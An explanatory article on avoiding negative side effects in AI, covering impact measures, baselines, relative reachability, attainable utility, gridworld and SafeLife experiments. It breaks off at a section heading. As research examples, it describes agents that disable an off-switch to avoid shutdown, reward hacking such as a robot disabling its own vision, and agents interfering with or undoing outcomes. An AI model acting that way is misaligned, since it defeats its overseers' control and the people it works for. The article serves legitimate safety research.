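# Avoiding side effects as a test of beneficial AI: what an agent must know about a person's values

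## What is a negative side effect, and why would avoiding it make an AI beneficial?

An AI agent can cause damage while carrying out its task. A robot that takes a box across a room may knock over a vase, and a program that removes a virus from a computer may delete files that the owner wanted to keep. A side effect is a change that the agent makes to the world and that its task did not require. It is negative when it is bad for the person the agent acts for, or for someone else. AI safety researchers have looked for ways to prevent negative side effects since the mid-2010s, and one proposed test of a beneficial AI is that it avoids them.

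The word "agent" has a broad meaning in this field. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, uses it for anything that perceives and acts, including a thermostat, whether or not it acts on someone's behalf. Economics calls the person an agent serves the principal, so an employer is a principal and the employee is the employer's agent. Russell draws this comparison but notes a difference. An employee has their own interests, whereas a robot has none, and people build it to benefit the principal. So if a robot ruins the principal's carpet, we should first suspect that somebody stated the task badly.

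### How a reinforcement-learning agent chooses

Most technical work on side effects assumes reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each moment the world is in some state, such as "robot at the door, box in hand, vase upright". The agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each step between states. The task reward measures how well the agent is doing its task. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, and the agent learns by searching for a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time.

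Later rewards count for less than early ones. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the agent maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, interpret γ as the probability that the task does not end at a given step, so γ = 0.9 means a one-in-ten chance each time that everything stops. The value function gives, for each state, the discounted total that the agent can expect from there onwards if it acts optimally.

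Reward and value can look very different. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with backgammon, where the reward is zero until the game ends and then some number between −192 and +192. The value of a mid-game position is a very complex function, because it averages over all future dice rolls. Similarly, a person who smells a rose in a garden gets a small reward, but the value of being in the garden at that moment depends on whether a wedding or a long prison sentence comes next.

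### The robot and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the side-effects problem in a form that much later work has kept. A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water is in the way. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

Suppose, for illustration, that the straight path takes four steps and breaks the vase, the detour takes six and avoids it, and the only reward is 1 on arrival. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the straight path is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 and the detour 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, so the agent breaks the vase, which has no effect on its reward. It would do the same to save a single step, which is why Amodei and colleagues warn of major disruptions for the sake of a tiny advantage in the task. In this example, a penalty for breaking the vase would change the agent's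 choice. If the vase breaks at the second step, any penalty above about 0.154 makes the detour better.

But the designer has to think of the vase first. The same robot could short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible disruption and set a penalty for each in advance. According to Krakovna and colleagues, designers usually adjust the reward function gradually by hand until the agent stops misbehaving. This is tedious, and it does nothing about effects that the designer neither foresaw nor observed. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designer really wanted something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", but nobody knows how to write those constraints down.

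In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a similar difficulty, the frame problem, which arises when a program uses logic to reason about actions. From the statement that moving a box changes the box's position, the program cannot infer that the walls keep their colour or that the lamp stays on. Somebody has to state these non-effects too, and with a hundred actions and a thousand facts there could be nearly a hundred thousand of them. Krakovna and colleagues see the same challenge in side effects, since the designer must consider every aspect of the environment that the agent should leave alone.

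Whether an agent may change the colour of the walls depends on what somebody wants, while whether moving a box changes their colour is a matter of fact. A program can answer many such factual questions with a default rule that whatever nobody mentions stays as it was. A comparable default for side effects is the impact measure, a number for how much the agent has changed the world, which the designer subtracts from the task reward as a penalty.

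A penalty on all change makes sense only if unrequested changes tend to be bad. Amodei and colleagues think that they do, on average, because the present state of an environment may already reflect what people prefer. Somebody put the vase on the table and the cable behind the desk, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. This argument is convincing for an office but less so for a flooded cellar, where nobody arranged anything and most changes do little harm. It also assumes random changes, and a capable agent's side effects are not random.

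### Why neglected variables end up at extremes

An agent that maximises an objective can also change things the objective leaves out. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) considers a world with n variables and an objective that depends on only k of them. A system that optimises this objective "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

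Suppose a garden robot has ten litres of water a day to divide between a lawn and a rose bed, with x litres for the lawn and y for the roses, so that x + y = 10. The principal cares about both, and each extra litre adds less to her satisfaction the more water the plants already have. Let her satisfaction be log₂x + log₂y. But she asked for a green lawn, so the task reward is x alone. Until now she has given the lawn two litres a day and the roses eight.

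| Lawn (x) | Roses (y) | Task reward | Principal's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.64 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3.17 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −3.32 |

Up to an even split, the task reward and her satisfaction rise together, and anyone watching would conclude that the reward was a good one. After that, the reward keeps rising while her satisfaction falls. At eight litres she is back where she started, and beyond that she would have been better off not using the robot. The robot's best policy under this reward is y = 0, and her satisfaction falls without limit as y approaches zero.

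The roses die because the robot is indifferent to them and they compete with the lawn for the same ten litres of water, much as the vase and the robot compete for the same stretch of floor. With unlimited water, the robot would have no reason to take any from the roses. Russell's "often" leaves room for this condition, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) states it precisely. In its model, the principal's utility depends on L attributes of a world with limited resources, and the agent's reward depends on only J of them. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete reward eventually leaves the principal arbitrarily worse off, whatever the starting state. Because the result concerns fixed rewards, one remedy in the paper is for the principal to change the reward at regular intervals, based on the current state of the resources. In the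 garden, she would check the roses after a few days and change the instruction.

### What does not count as a side effect

A robot that never delivers the box has failed at its task, which is different from causing a side effect. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) uses a broader definition that includes effects that stop the agent from finishing. One of its examples is a self-driving car in Boston that avoided obstacles, as its programmers intended, and so stopped for seagulls that would not move. That looks more like a task failure, which happened because the car lacked the knowledge that it could edge forward and startle the birds. A clearer example from the paper is a car that drives fast through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian. The car still arrives, and its speed was even optimal for travel time. Damage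 of this sort is harder to identify at design time, presumably because the agent still succeeds at its task.

Some damage is a necessary part of the task, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that a side effect is an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for the agent's objective. It isn't always clear what counts as unnecessary. Going around the vase takes two extra steps. If it took two hundred, or if every road to the destination had puddles, somebody would have to decide how much delay to accept to avoid breaking the vase or splashing a pedestrian. Saisubramanian and colleagues say this decision requires feedback from users, since it depends on how much they will tolerate.

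Reward hacking is a different fault in the objective. Amodei and colleagues use the term for an easy solution that formally maximises the reward but perverts the designer's intent, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its own vision and leaves the cleaning undone. The garden robot would be reward hacking if it painted the lawn green. Killing the roses is a side effect, because the robot does water the lawn.

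Some side effects are externalities, but neither category contains the other. In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. The soaked pedestrian bears an externality, whereas the principal's own broken vase is a side effect that harms no outsider. If a principal asks a robot to fell a tree that shades the neighbour's terrace, the neighbour's loss of shade is an externality but not a side effect, because the task required it. Amodei and colleagues regard side effects as a proxy for negative externalities, in a broad sense that covers harm to the interests of any person or other agent (what counts as harm is itself disputed). They point out that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

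### What "beneficial" means

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, ask for systems that "do what we want them to do". Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* is more specific, defining machines as beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve our objectives. This definition replaces what Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and judge its intelligence by how well it achieves that objective. The definition is not ethically neutral, and Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that talk of beneficial AI can commit those who use it to the greatest good for the greatest number.

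Russell uses "our objectives" to mean preferences among lotteries over complete futures. A complete future is a whole course the world might take, and a lottery assigns probabilities to such futures. For example, the box might be delivered with the vase broken in one future and intact in another. A complete objective therefore already accounts for side effects. The distinction between a task and its side effects arises only because the task reward covers just part of what the principal wants.

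On this definition, an agent that wrecks what its principal cares about is not achieving her objectives, however well it does the task. Avoiding negative side effects therefore seems broadly necessary for being beneficial, but requiring an agent to avoid all of them would be too strict. Russell's "beneficial" comes in degrees, and an ambulance that soaks a pedestrian on its way to a heart attack patient still does a lot of good. Avoiding side effects is also far from sufficient, since a robot that never moves may cause none and still be of no help.

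Krakovna gives the test a more ambitious role, in which avoiding side effects could be a minimal substitute for learning all human values. In an interview, she describes research on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment". Human values are complicated and hard to specify, but a general heuristic such as low impact might capture much of what people do not want. An agent that followed it might never do exactly what people want, but it would still avoid catastrophes. She doubts, however, that a useful impact measure can be value-agnostic, meaning defined without any information about what people value.

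Her example of a catastrophe is an AI that sets out to make as many paperclips as possible and converts the earth into paperclips. This fits poorly with her own definition, because using up the earth is necessary for an agent whose objective is to make as many paperclips as possible. The conversion is a side effect only relative to what the person who wanted paperclips had in mind.

### Negative for whom, and by which values

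Whether the test serves as a necessary condition or as a substitute for human values, someone must decide which effects are negative. Applying the condition requires knowing which changes were bad, and trusting a heuristic like low impact requires checking that it forbids the right things. Physical facts don't settle either question. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that a robot may observe the scratch it made on a wall without knowing that the scratch is undesirable. Similarly, a vase may be an heirloom, an unwanted wedding present, or a guest's property.

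Apart from its use in "value function", the word "value" has two senses, which Russell distinguishes in a passage from his book *Human Compatible*, reprinted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*. The technical sense is roughly the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise", while in the ordinary sense values help people resolve moral dilemmas. Russell means the technical sense, and he prefers the word "preferences" because it keeps morality out of it. A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, whatever the reason, whereas a moral value is something a person holds to be right or required, whether or not they want it. When critics ask whose values he would install in machines, Russell replies that he would install none. He says machines should learn to predict which life each individual would prefer, and that there will have to be trade-offs where people's preferences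 conflict.

This reply deals with disagreement between people, but it helps less when one person's own values conflict. Suppose a principal tells an agent to order dinner for eight as cheaply as it can, and the agent orders veal. She likes veal but believes it is wrong to buy it, and the task didn't require buying it. The order had a negative side effect if we judge it by her conviction, but not if we judge it by her taste. An agent that has learned about her only from old restaurant bills may have seen plenty of evidence of her taste and none of her conviction.

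## How can an agent limit its impact without being told what people value?

An agent that knows nothing about its principal's tastes or convictions can still try to change as little as possible while it does its task. With an impact measure, its reward at each step becomes:

total reward = r(s, a) − λ · d(sₜ ; s′ₜ)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s. The actual state after t steps is sₜ, and the baseline s′ₜ is the state the designer compares it with. The deviation measure d gives the difference between these two states as a number, and λ (lambda) is the penalty per unit of deviation, in units of task reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) treats the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices, and shows that a bad choice of either one gives the agent bad incentives.

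A designer could instead forbid irreversible changes. That would save the vase, but it would also stop an agent from making an omelette, however much somebody wanted one. A penalty with a suitable λ would let the agent break eggs for the large reward of an omelette, but would deter it from breaking the vase for the small gain of a shorter path.

### A world in which nobody switched the AI on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, considered a much more powerful agent than a robot carrying a box. A very capable AI told to filter spam from one account could do so by shutting down the internet. They penalize impact in general instead of listing everything such a system must not do. Its utility function is U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R is the penalty for impact, and μ plays the same role as λ. They put an upper bound on u that the AI can get close to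 fairly easily, but leave R unbounded. Otherwise, a large enough gain in u could outweigh any amount of disruption.

Their baseline is a world in which the AI was never turned on. To give that world a definite probability, they send the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal arrives. The AI should then keep the world given X similar to the world given ¬X (not X).

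The two worlds can't be identical, because any action at all moves some atoms and the differences spread. One of their proposals is to describe the world with millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the list of values that these variables take in world w, then

R = max over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

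An AI's impact can be measured as the largest difference that switching it on makes to the probability of any combination of values for a set of variables describing the world. The hope is that no AI could seize power without disturbing some of these variables, and nobody has to define them precisely for this purpose.

The formula compares probabilities because small causes can have large effects that nobody could foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein think the breakfast should still count as low impact, since many other small things could have changed the result.

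Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest taking a large set of utility functions and checking that the AI's presence makes little expected difference to any of them. Later researchers used a similar idea in gridworlds, which are small boards where an agent moves one square at a time. A computer can calculate the penalty in a gridworld, but Armstrong and Levinstein's AI would have to rely on its best estimate of its penalty, R.

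### Three baselines

The obvious baseline for measuring an agent's impact is the starting state. This works well in a room where only the agent moves anything. But most places change by themselves, and there this baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent those changes.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish of sushi moves one square along the belt after every action, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end. The agent's only task is to walk to a goal square, and it can ignore the sushi without losing time. But once the person has eaten, nobody can restore the starting state. An agent penalized for this loss will take the sushi off the belt. This is interference, in which the agent prevents changes that it did not cause and that have nothing to do with its task.

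The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. A gridworld agent usually has a "no-op" action, which has the same effect as switching it off for one step. The agent would reach the baseline by repeating this action from the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so saving it makes the world differ from the baseline. The agent receives a penalty for this difference at every step while the vase stays whole. Its best policy is to take the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Undoing one's own results in this way is called offsetting.

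Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to avoid this. At each step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the baseline now includes a safe vase. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes the change, and is never penalized for doing nothing.

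Comparing states just one step later misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a broken vase. Both groups of researchers therefore use inaction rollouts, in which a model of the environment predicts what would follow if the agent did nothing from now on, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. The vase breaks only in the prediction from the actual state, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues compare them at all later moments, with less weight on distant ones.

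### Measuring the distance between two states

One way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x ; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, E is the expected value, and γᵣ is a discount factor for reachability, above 0 and at most 1. (This R has nothing to do with Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty.) With γᵣ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The unreachability measure is then

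d = 1 − R(sₜ ; s′ₜ)

With γᵣ = 1, the penalty does not depend on distance and applies only to changes that the agent cannot reverse. But any irreversible change makes the baseline unreachable and so incurs the maximum penalty of 1. The agent therefore receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, and once it has broken one, it has no reason to spare the rest.

Relative reachability takes every possible state into account:

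d = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(s′ₜ ; y) − R(sₜ ; y), 0 )

The sum runs over all states y, and |S| is the number of states. The agent incurs a penalty for each y that is harder to reach from its current state than from the baseline, and no penalty if y is equally easy or easier to reach. The measure is the average of these penalties over all states.

Attainable utility replaces the states with a set of K auxiliary rewards, which are scoring rules that need have nothing to do with the task:

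d = (1/K) · Σ | Vᵢ(s′ₜ) − Vᵢ(sₜ) |

Vᵢ(s) is the value of state s if the agent pursues auxiliary reward i instead of its task. If each auxiliary reward gives 1 for reaching one particular state, attainable utility becomes very similar to relative reachability. The remaining difference is that attainable utility uses an absolute value, which penalizes gains in ability as well as losses.

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming more capable, as well as less, to discourage it from resisting shutdown. Suppose somebody will shut the agent down unless it acts. In the baseline the agent is off and can achieve nothing, so escaping shutdown raises all its auxiliary values. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the escape, but a penalty on any change gives the agent a strong reason to let the shutdown happen. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also make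 it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot can reach its goal in two steps by walking through a vase, or in four by going around it, again with a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9. The short route gives a discounted reward of 0.9² = 0.81 and the detour gives 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, so taking the detour lowers the robot's discounted reward by 0.81 − 0.656 = 0.154.

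We can now add a relative reachability penalty with γᵣ = 1. A state specifies where the robot is and whether the vase is whole, so the vase is whole in half of all states. Once the robot has broken the vase, it can reach none of these, so d = ½. If the penalty applies once and is not discounted, the short route is worth 0.81 − 0.5λ. The detour carries no penalty, because the robot could always walk back. The agent therefore takes the detour when 0.5λ > 0.154, that is, when λ exceeds about 0.31.

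Now suppose the vase blocks the only corridor. Breaking the vase to deliver is still worth 0.81 − 0.5λ, but the alternative is to stay put and earn nothing, so the robot delivers only if λ is below 1.62. A designer who wants the robot to break the vase only when it can't deliver otherwise has to choose a λ between 0.31 and 1.62. A designer who would rather lose the delivery than the vase needs a λ above 1.62.

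By the same calculation, breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, breaking two puts three quarters out of reach, and breaking three puts seven eighths out of reach. Relative reachability therefore distinguishes one broken vase from a hundred, which unreachability cannot do. But each further vase adds only half as much to the measure as the one before. The eleventh adds about 0.0005, so a robot that has already broken ten has little reason to spare another. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which would change these numbers.

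### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of these baselines and deviation measures on the sushi belt, the vase belt and a third gridworld, in which a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box aside and can later push it back. Even the second push is strictly irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box after pushing it back and so never restores the exact starting state.

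| Baseline | Deviation measure | Box | Sushi belt | Vase belt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting state | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Fail | Pass | Pass only if undiscounted |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Pass only if undiscounted and for losses only |
| Inaction | Attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Fail, or unreliable |
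| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Unreachability failed the box test with every baseline because both pushes received the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shorter path. It passed the sushi belt test with the starting-state baseline by accident, for a similar reason. The agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always 1 and did not affect its choices.

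On the vase belt, one version of relative reachability avoided offsetting even with the ordinary inaction baseline. This version ignores how far away a state is and penalizes only the loss of reachable states. An agent that has rescued the vase can still break it, so it can reach every state that it could have reached from the baseline. The rescue therefore incurs no penalty, and the agent has nothing to offset.

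These tests were fairly generous. For each penalty and each gridworld, the researchers tried eight values of λ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best on a score representing the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. A pass therefore means that some value of λ works, but finding it required knowing what the designer wanted. The agent also used a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

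Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests, including one with an off-switch and one with a person whom the agent should not bump into. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses the reward

R(s, a) − λ · Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) | / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R(s, a) is the task reward, ∅ is the no-op, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent can expect to collect of auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty from depending on the arbitrary scale of the auxiliary rewards. It also sets an upper limit on λ in these tests. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent can then collect no auxiliary reward, so the fraction equals 1 and finishing the task is worth 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. The researchers loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward may be misspecified.

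With the stepwise baseline, a penalty for any change and a model with which to look nine steps ahead, the agent passed all five tests. Changing one of these choices made it fail at least one:

- With the starting state as its baseline, it stopped a pallet that was on its way to a person, and it disabled the off-switch.
- With the inaction baseline, it put the rescued vase back on the belt.
- When it paid only for losses, it disabled the off-switch.
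- It also disabled the off-switch when it had no model for looking ahead. After one step of inaction it could still disable the switch on the next step, so the two options looked almost the same.

Relative reachability failed the vase and off-switch tests when it used an inaction baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would have passed all five tests if it had used their baseline and penalized any change, so their results are mainly evidence for these two choices.

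More surprisingly, the auxiliary rewards were random. The researchers drew 30 of them by default, and in the box test five were enough. If the ability to earn one reward had nothing to do with the ability to earn another, they would have needed an enormous number before one happened to protect the box. Their explanation is that most goals depend on the same things. An agent that wedges a box in a corner is worse at every goal that involves moving the box, and one of those may be the goal the designer should have written down. (Whether a random set of goals is really free of assumptions about what people value is a separate matter.)

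### The open door

The stepwise baseline did best in these tests, but it can miss side effects when doing nothing would itself cause damage. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, since the crash in the baseline would wreck everything in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline than doing nothing, but it is hard to define a default like this that works for every task.

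In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues describe a more basic problem. An agent must open the front door of a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the inaction rollout includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalized whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the baseline now includes the broken vase too. Closing the door would save the vase but would not increase the agent's reward, so the agent leaves it open and goes to the shop.

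With the ordinary inaction baseline, the agent would still be at home with the door shut and the vase unbroken, so it has a reason to close the door. Closing the door is offsetting, since the agent undoes the effect of its own earlier action. This offsetting is good because nobody wanted the door open for its own sake, whereas putting the rescued vase back on the belt is bad offsetting because the rescue was the point of the task. The stepwise baseline removes the agent's incentive to do either.

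Krakovna and colleagues recommend returning to a baseline that runs from the start of the task and using the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. If the agent earns a reward in every state where the vase is whole, rather than only once for lifting it off the belt, it loses reward by putting the vase back. This requires more of the designer, but they think it is reasonable because describing what the agent should achieve is much easier than listing everything it should leave alone.

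### Future tasks

The same paper derives a penalty from a reason for caring about side effects, namely that people may want the agent to do something else later in the same place. An agent that has broken the vase cannot put flowers in it tomorrow. So the agent earns an auxiliary reward for its ability to complete possible future tasks:

auxiliary reward = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[γᴺ]

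Each future task i is to reach a particular goal state, and N is the number of steps needed to reach it from state s. F(i) is the probability of task i, which the researchers set equal for all goal states. β is the importance of future tasks relative to the current one. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and otherwise 1 − γ, the chance that it ends at that step.

In this form, the method leads to interference. If the person eats the sushi, future tasks that require it become impossible, so the agent takes it away from her. The paper analyses a world with two states, which we can think of as "uneaten" and "eaten". With γ = 0.9, the agent lets her eat only if future tasks are at least ten times as likely to require eaten sushi as uneaten sushi.

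To prevent this, the researchers add an imaginary reference agent, which has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. Both agents then pursue the goal of the future task, and the real agent gets its reward only when both have reached it. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the reward is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers.

Suppose again that γ = 0.9 and the future task is to put flowers in the vase. If the reference agent needs three steps and the real agent needs five because it has wandered off, the real agent gets 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 instead of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. If the real agent has broken the vase, it can never complete the task and gets nothing. If it has taken the sushi, it gains no advantage on future tasks that need sushi. The person has eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world, so the reference agent can never complete those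 tasks, and the real agent therefore earns nothing for completing them.

Krakovna and colleagues say an interference incentive exists if some policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy when there is no task reward. They prove that their method creates no such incentive in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one possible result. The main step of the proof is that the larger of n and n′ is never less than n′, so the real agent can never earn more than it would have by following the baseline. In a deterministic world, the method also gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

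The guarantee doesn't extend to worlds with chance events. Suppose that one time in ten a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase. The agent should leave her alone when she does, and should avoid breaking the vase itself the other nine times. To do both, it must compare its effects with what would have happened on that particular occasion, rather than with an average over all occasions. In a simulation, a programmer can rerun the same random events without the agent. The researchers say it is unclear how anyone could do this outside a simulation.

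The researchers tested the method on the sushi belt, a vase, the box, and two puzzles in which an agent collects coins and may push boxes against walls to get there faster. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the starting state did no better on the box and the coin puzzles than one with no auxiliary reward. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent lost that reward once it took one and then had no reason to be careful with the boxes. The exact version of the future-task method, with the reference agent, caused no side effects or interference wherever the researchers could run it, but it ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes. On that puzzle, a neural network that estimated the values of future tasks cut side effects from 3 per episode to about 1.04.

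The researchers set β to the highest value that still let the agent finish its task (or, with the neural network, earn at least 90% of the full reward). They could check this from the task reward alone, without a score for the designer's true preferences.

### Attainable utility in SafeLife

Calculating relative reachability exactly requires the distance between every pair of states, which is impossible to compute in a large environment. Attainable utility requires only the value of a few auxiliary rewards, which an agent can learn to estimate. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests this approach in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. Wainwright and Eckersley developed SafeLife from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, and a small disturbance can grow into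 chaos. SafeLife adds an agent that moves around the grid and can create and destroy cells.

The agent earned its task reward by building patterns of grey cells in marked places or by removing red cells. Green cells, which stood for things people would want the agent to leave alone, did not affect the task reward. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. A score of zero was perfect, and disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4.

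The researchers used a single auxiliary reward, which they did not design to protect anything. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress what the agent had seen into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could get from each situation. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, it learned the task with the penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

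| Task | Task reward | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% |

It is surprising that a penalty increased the task reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning, since an agent that had already found the best policy for the task could not have earned more task reward with a penalty.

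An agent with a cruder penalty, which roughly counted the cells that differed from the starting state, caused fewer side effects in two of the four tasks, but it consistently earned less task reward. In those two tasks, little changed without the agent. When yellow cells appeared at random, this agent wandered and usually earned nothing. This fits the result from the sushi belt, where the starting state was also a poor baseline because the world changed by itself.

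The method was sensitive to its settings. The agent became more cautious when λ rose to 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, which surprised the researchers because using more had helped in the small gridworlds. A different random auxiliary reward, made without the compressing network, reduced side effects only slightly in most tasks but cut them by 48% in the one with yellow cells. Side effects also tended to increase when the agent trained on a wider variety of levels. In the main comparison, the researchers tested each agent on the levels it had trained on, so the table gives little evidence about how the agents would behave in unfamiliar surroundings. The penalty also can't prevent damage during training, before the agent has learned to respond to it.

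### What later work has done with these measures

These methods date from 2017 to 2020. Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly cite them as background, criticise them, or borrow one component. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), impact measures work only in relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, because the agent must observe the state of the world, which it cannot fully do in an open-ended environment. SafeLife is much larger than the early gridworlds, but it is still a grid with a built-in no-op. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested partially observable environments.

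*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts the stepwise inaction baseline but penalises only negative changes in value. The earlier off-switch results are a reason to be cautious about that choice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses a similar baseline as a standard for judging how badly an agent has performed. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects relative reachability with research on reversibility, in which an agent can learn which actions are irreversible from the usual order of events.

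Other critics object that these methods protect only the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this objection to both the future-task and attainable-utility methods. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) makes a related argument about bystanders. Suppose a household robot locks the pantry and fetches food whenever someone asks. Every state in which that person has food is still reachable, so a reachability measure would register no loss, but the person can no longer get food without the robot. The paper proposes measuring how much a bystander's own actions still influence what happens.

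The most direct extension of attainable utility preservation is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026). Overman and Bayati point out that the original method requires the best achievable value of every auxiliary reward, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often things will go wrong. They replace the auxiliary values with scores from any source, such as smaller AI models that check an agent's proposed actions. The agent is penalized for the difference between an action's scores and those of a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else.

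They also adjust λ as the agent works:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the loss from the last action, between 0 and 1, α is the rate of bad outcomes the user will accept, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a bad outcome (ℓ = 1) raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one (ℓ = 0) lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel one bad one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of bad outcomes settles at or below α if a high enough λ makes the agent choose the cautious alternative and that alternative is safe. In their tests on software repairs and text-based games, the actual rates closely matched the targets. Adjusting λ this way removes the need to guess it in advance, but somebody has to decide which outcomes count as losses.

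## Can side effects be measured without reference to human values?

In the gridworld tests, random auxiliary rewards protected boxes and vases that nobody had mentioned, which suggested that an impact measure might work without reference to human values. Researchers debated whether one could, mostly between 2018 and 2021. The question matters because if a good impact measure needs a full account of human values, using one doesn't avoid the difficulty of providing that account.

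### The case for a value-agnostic measure

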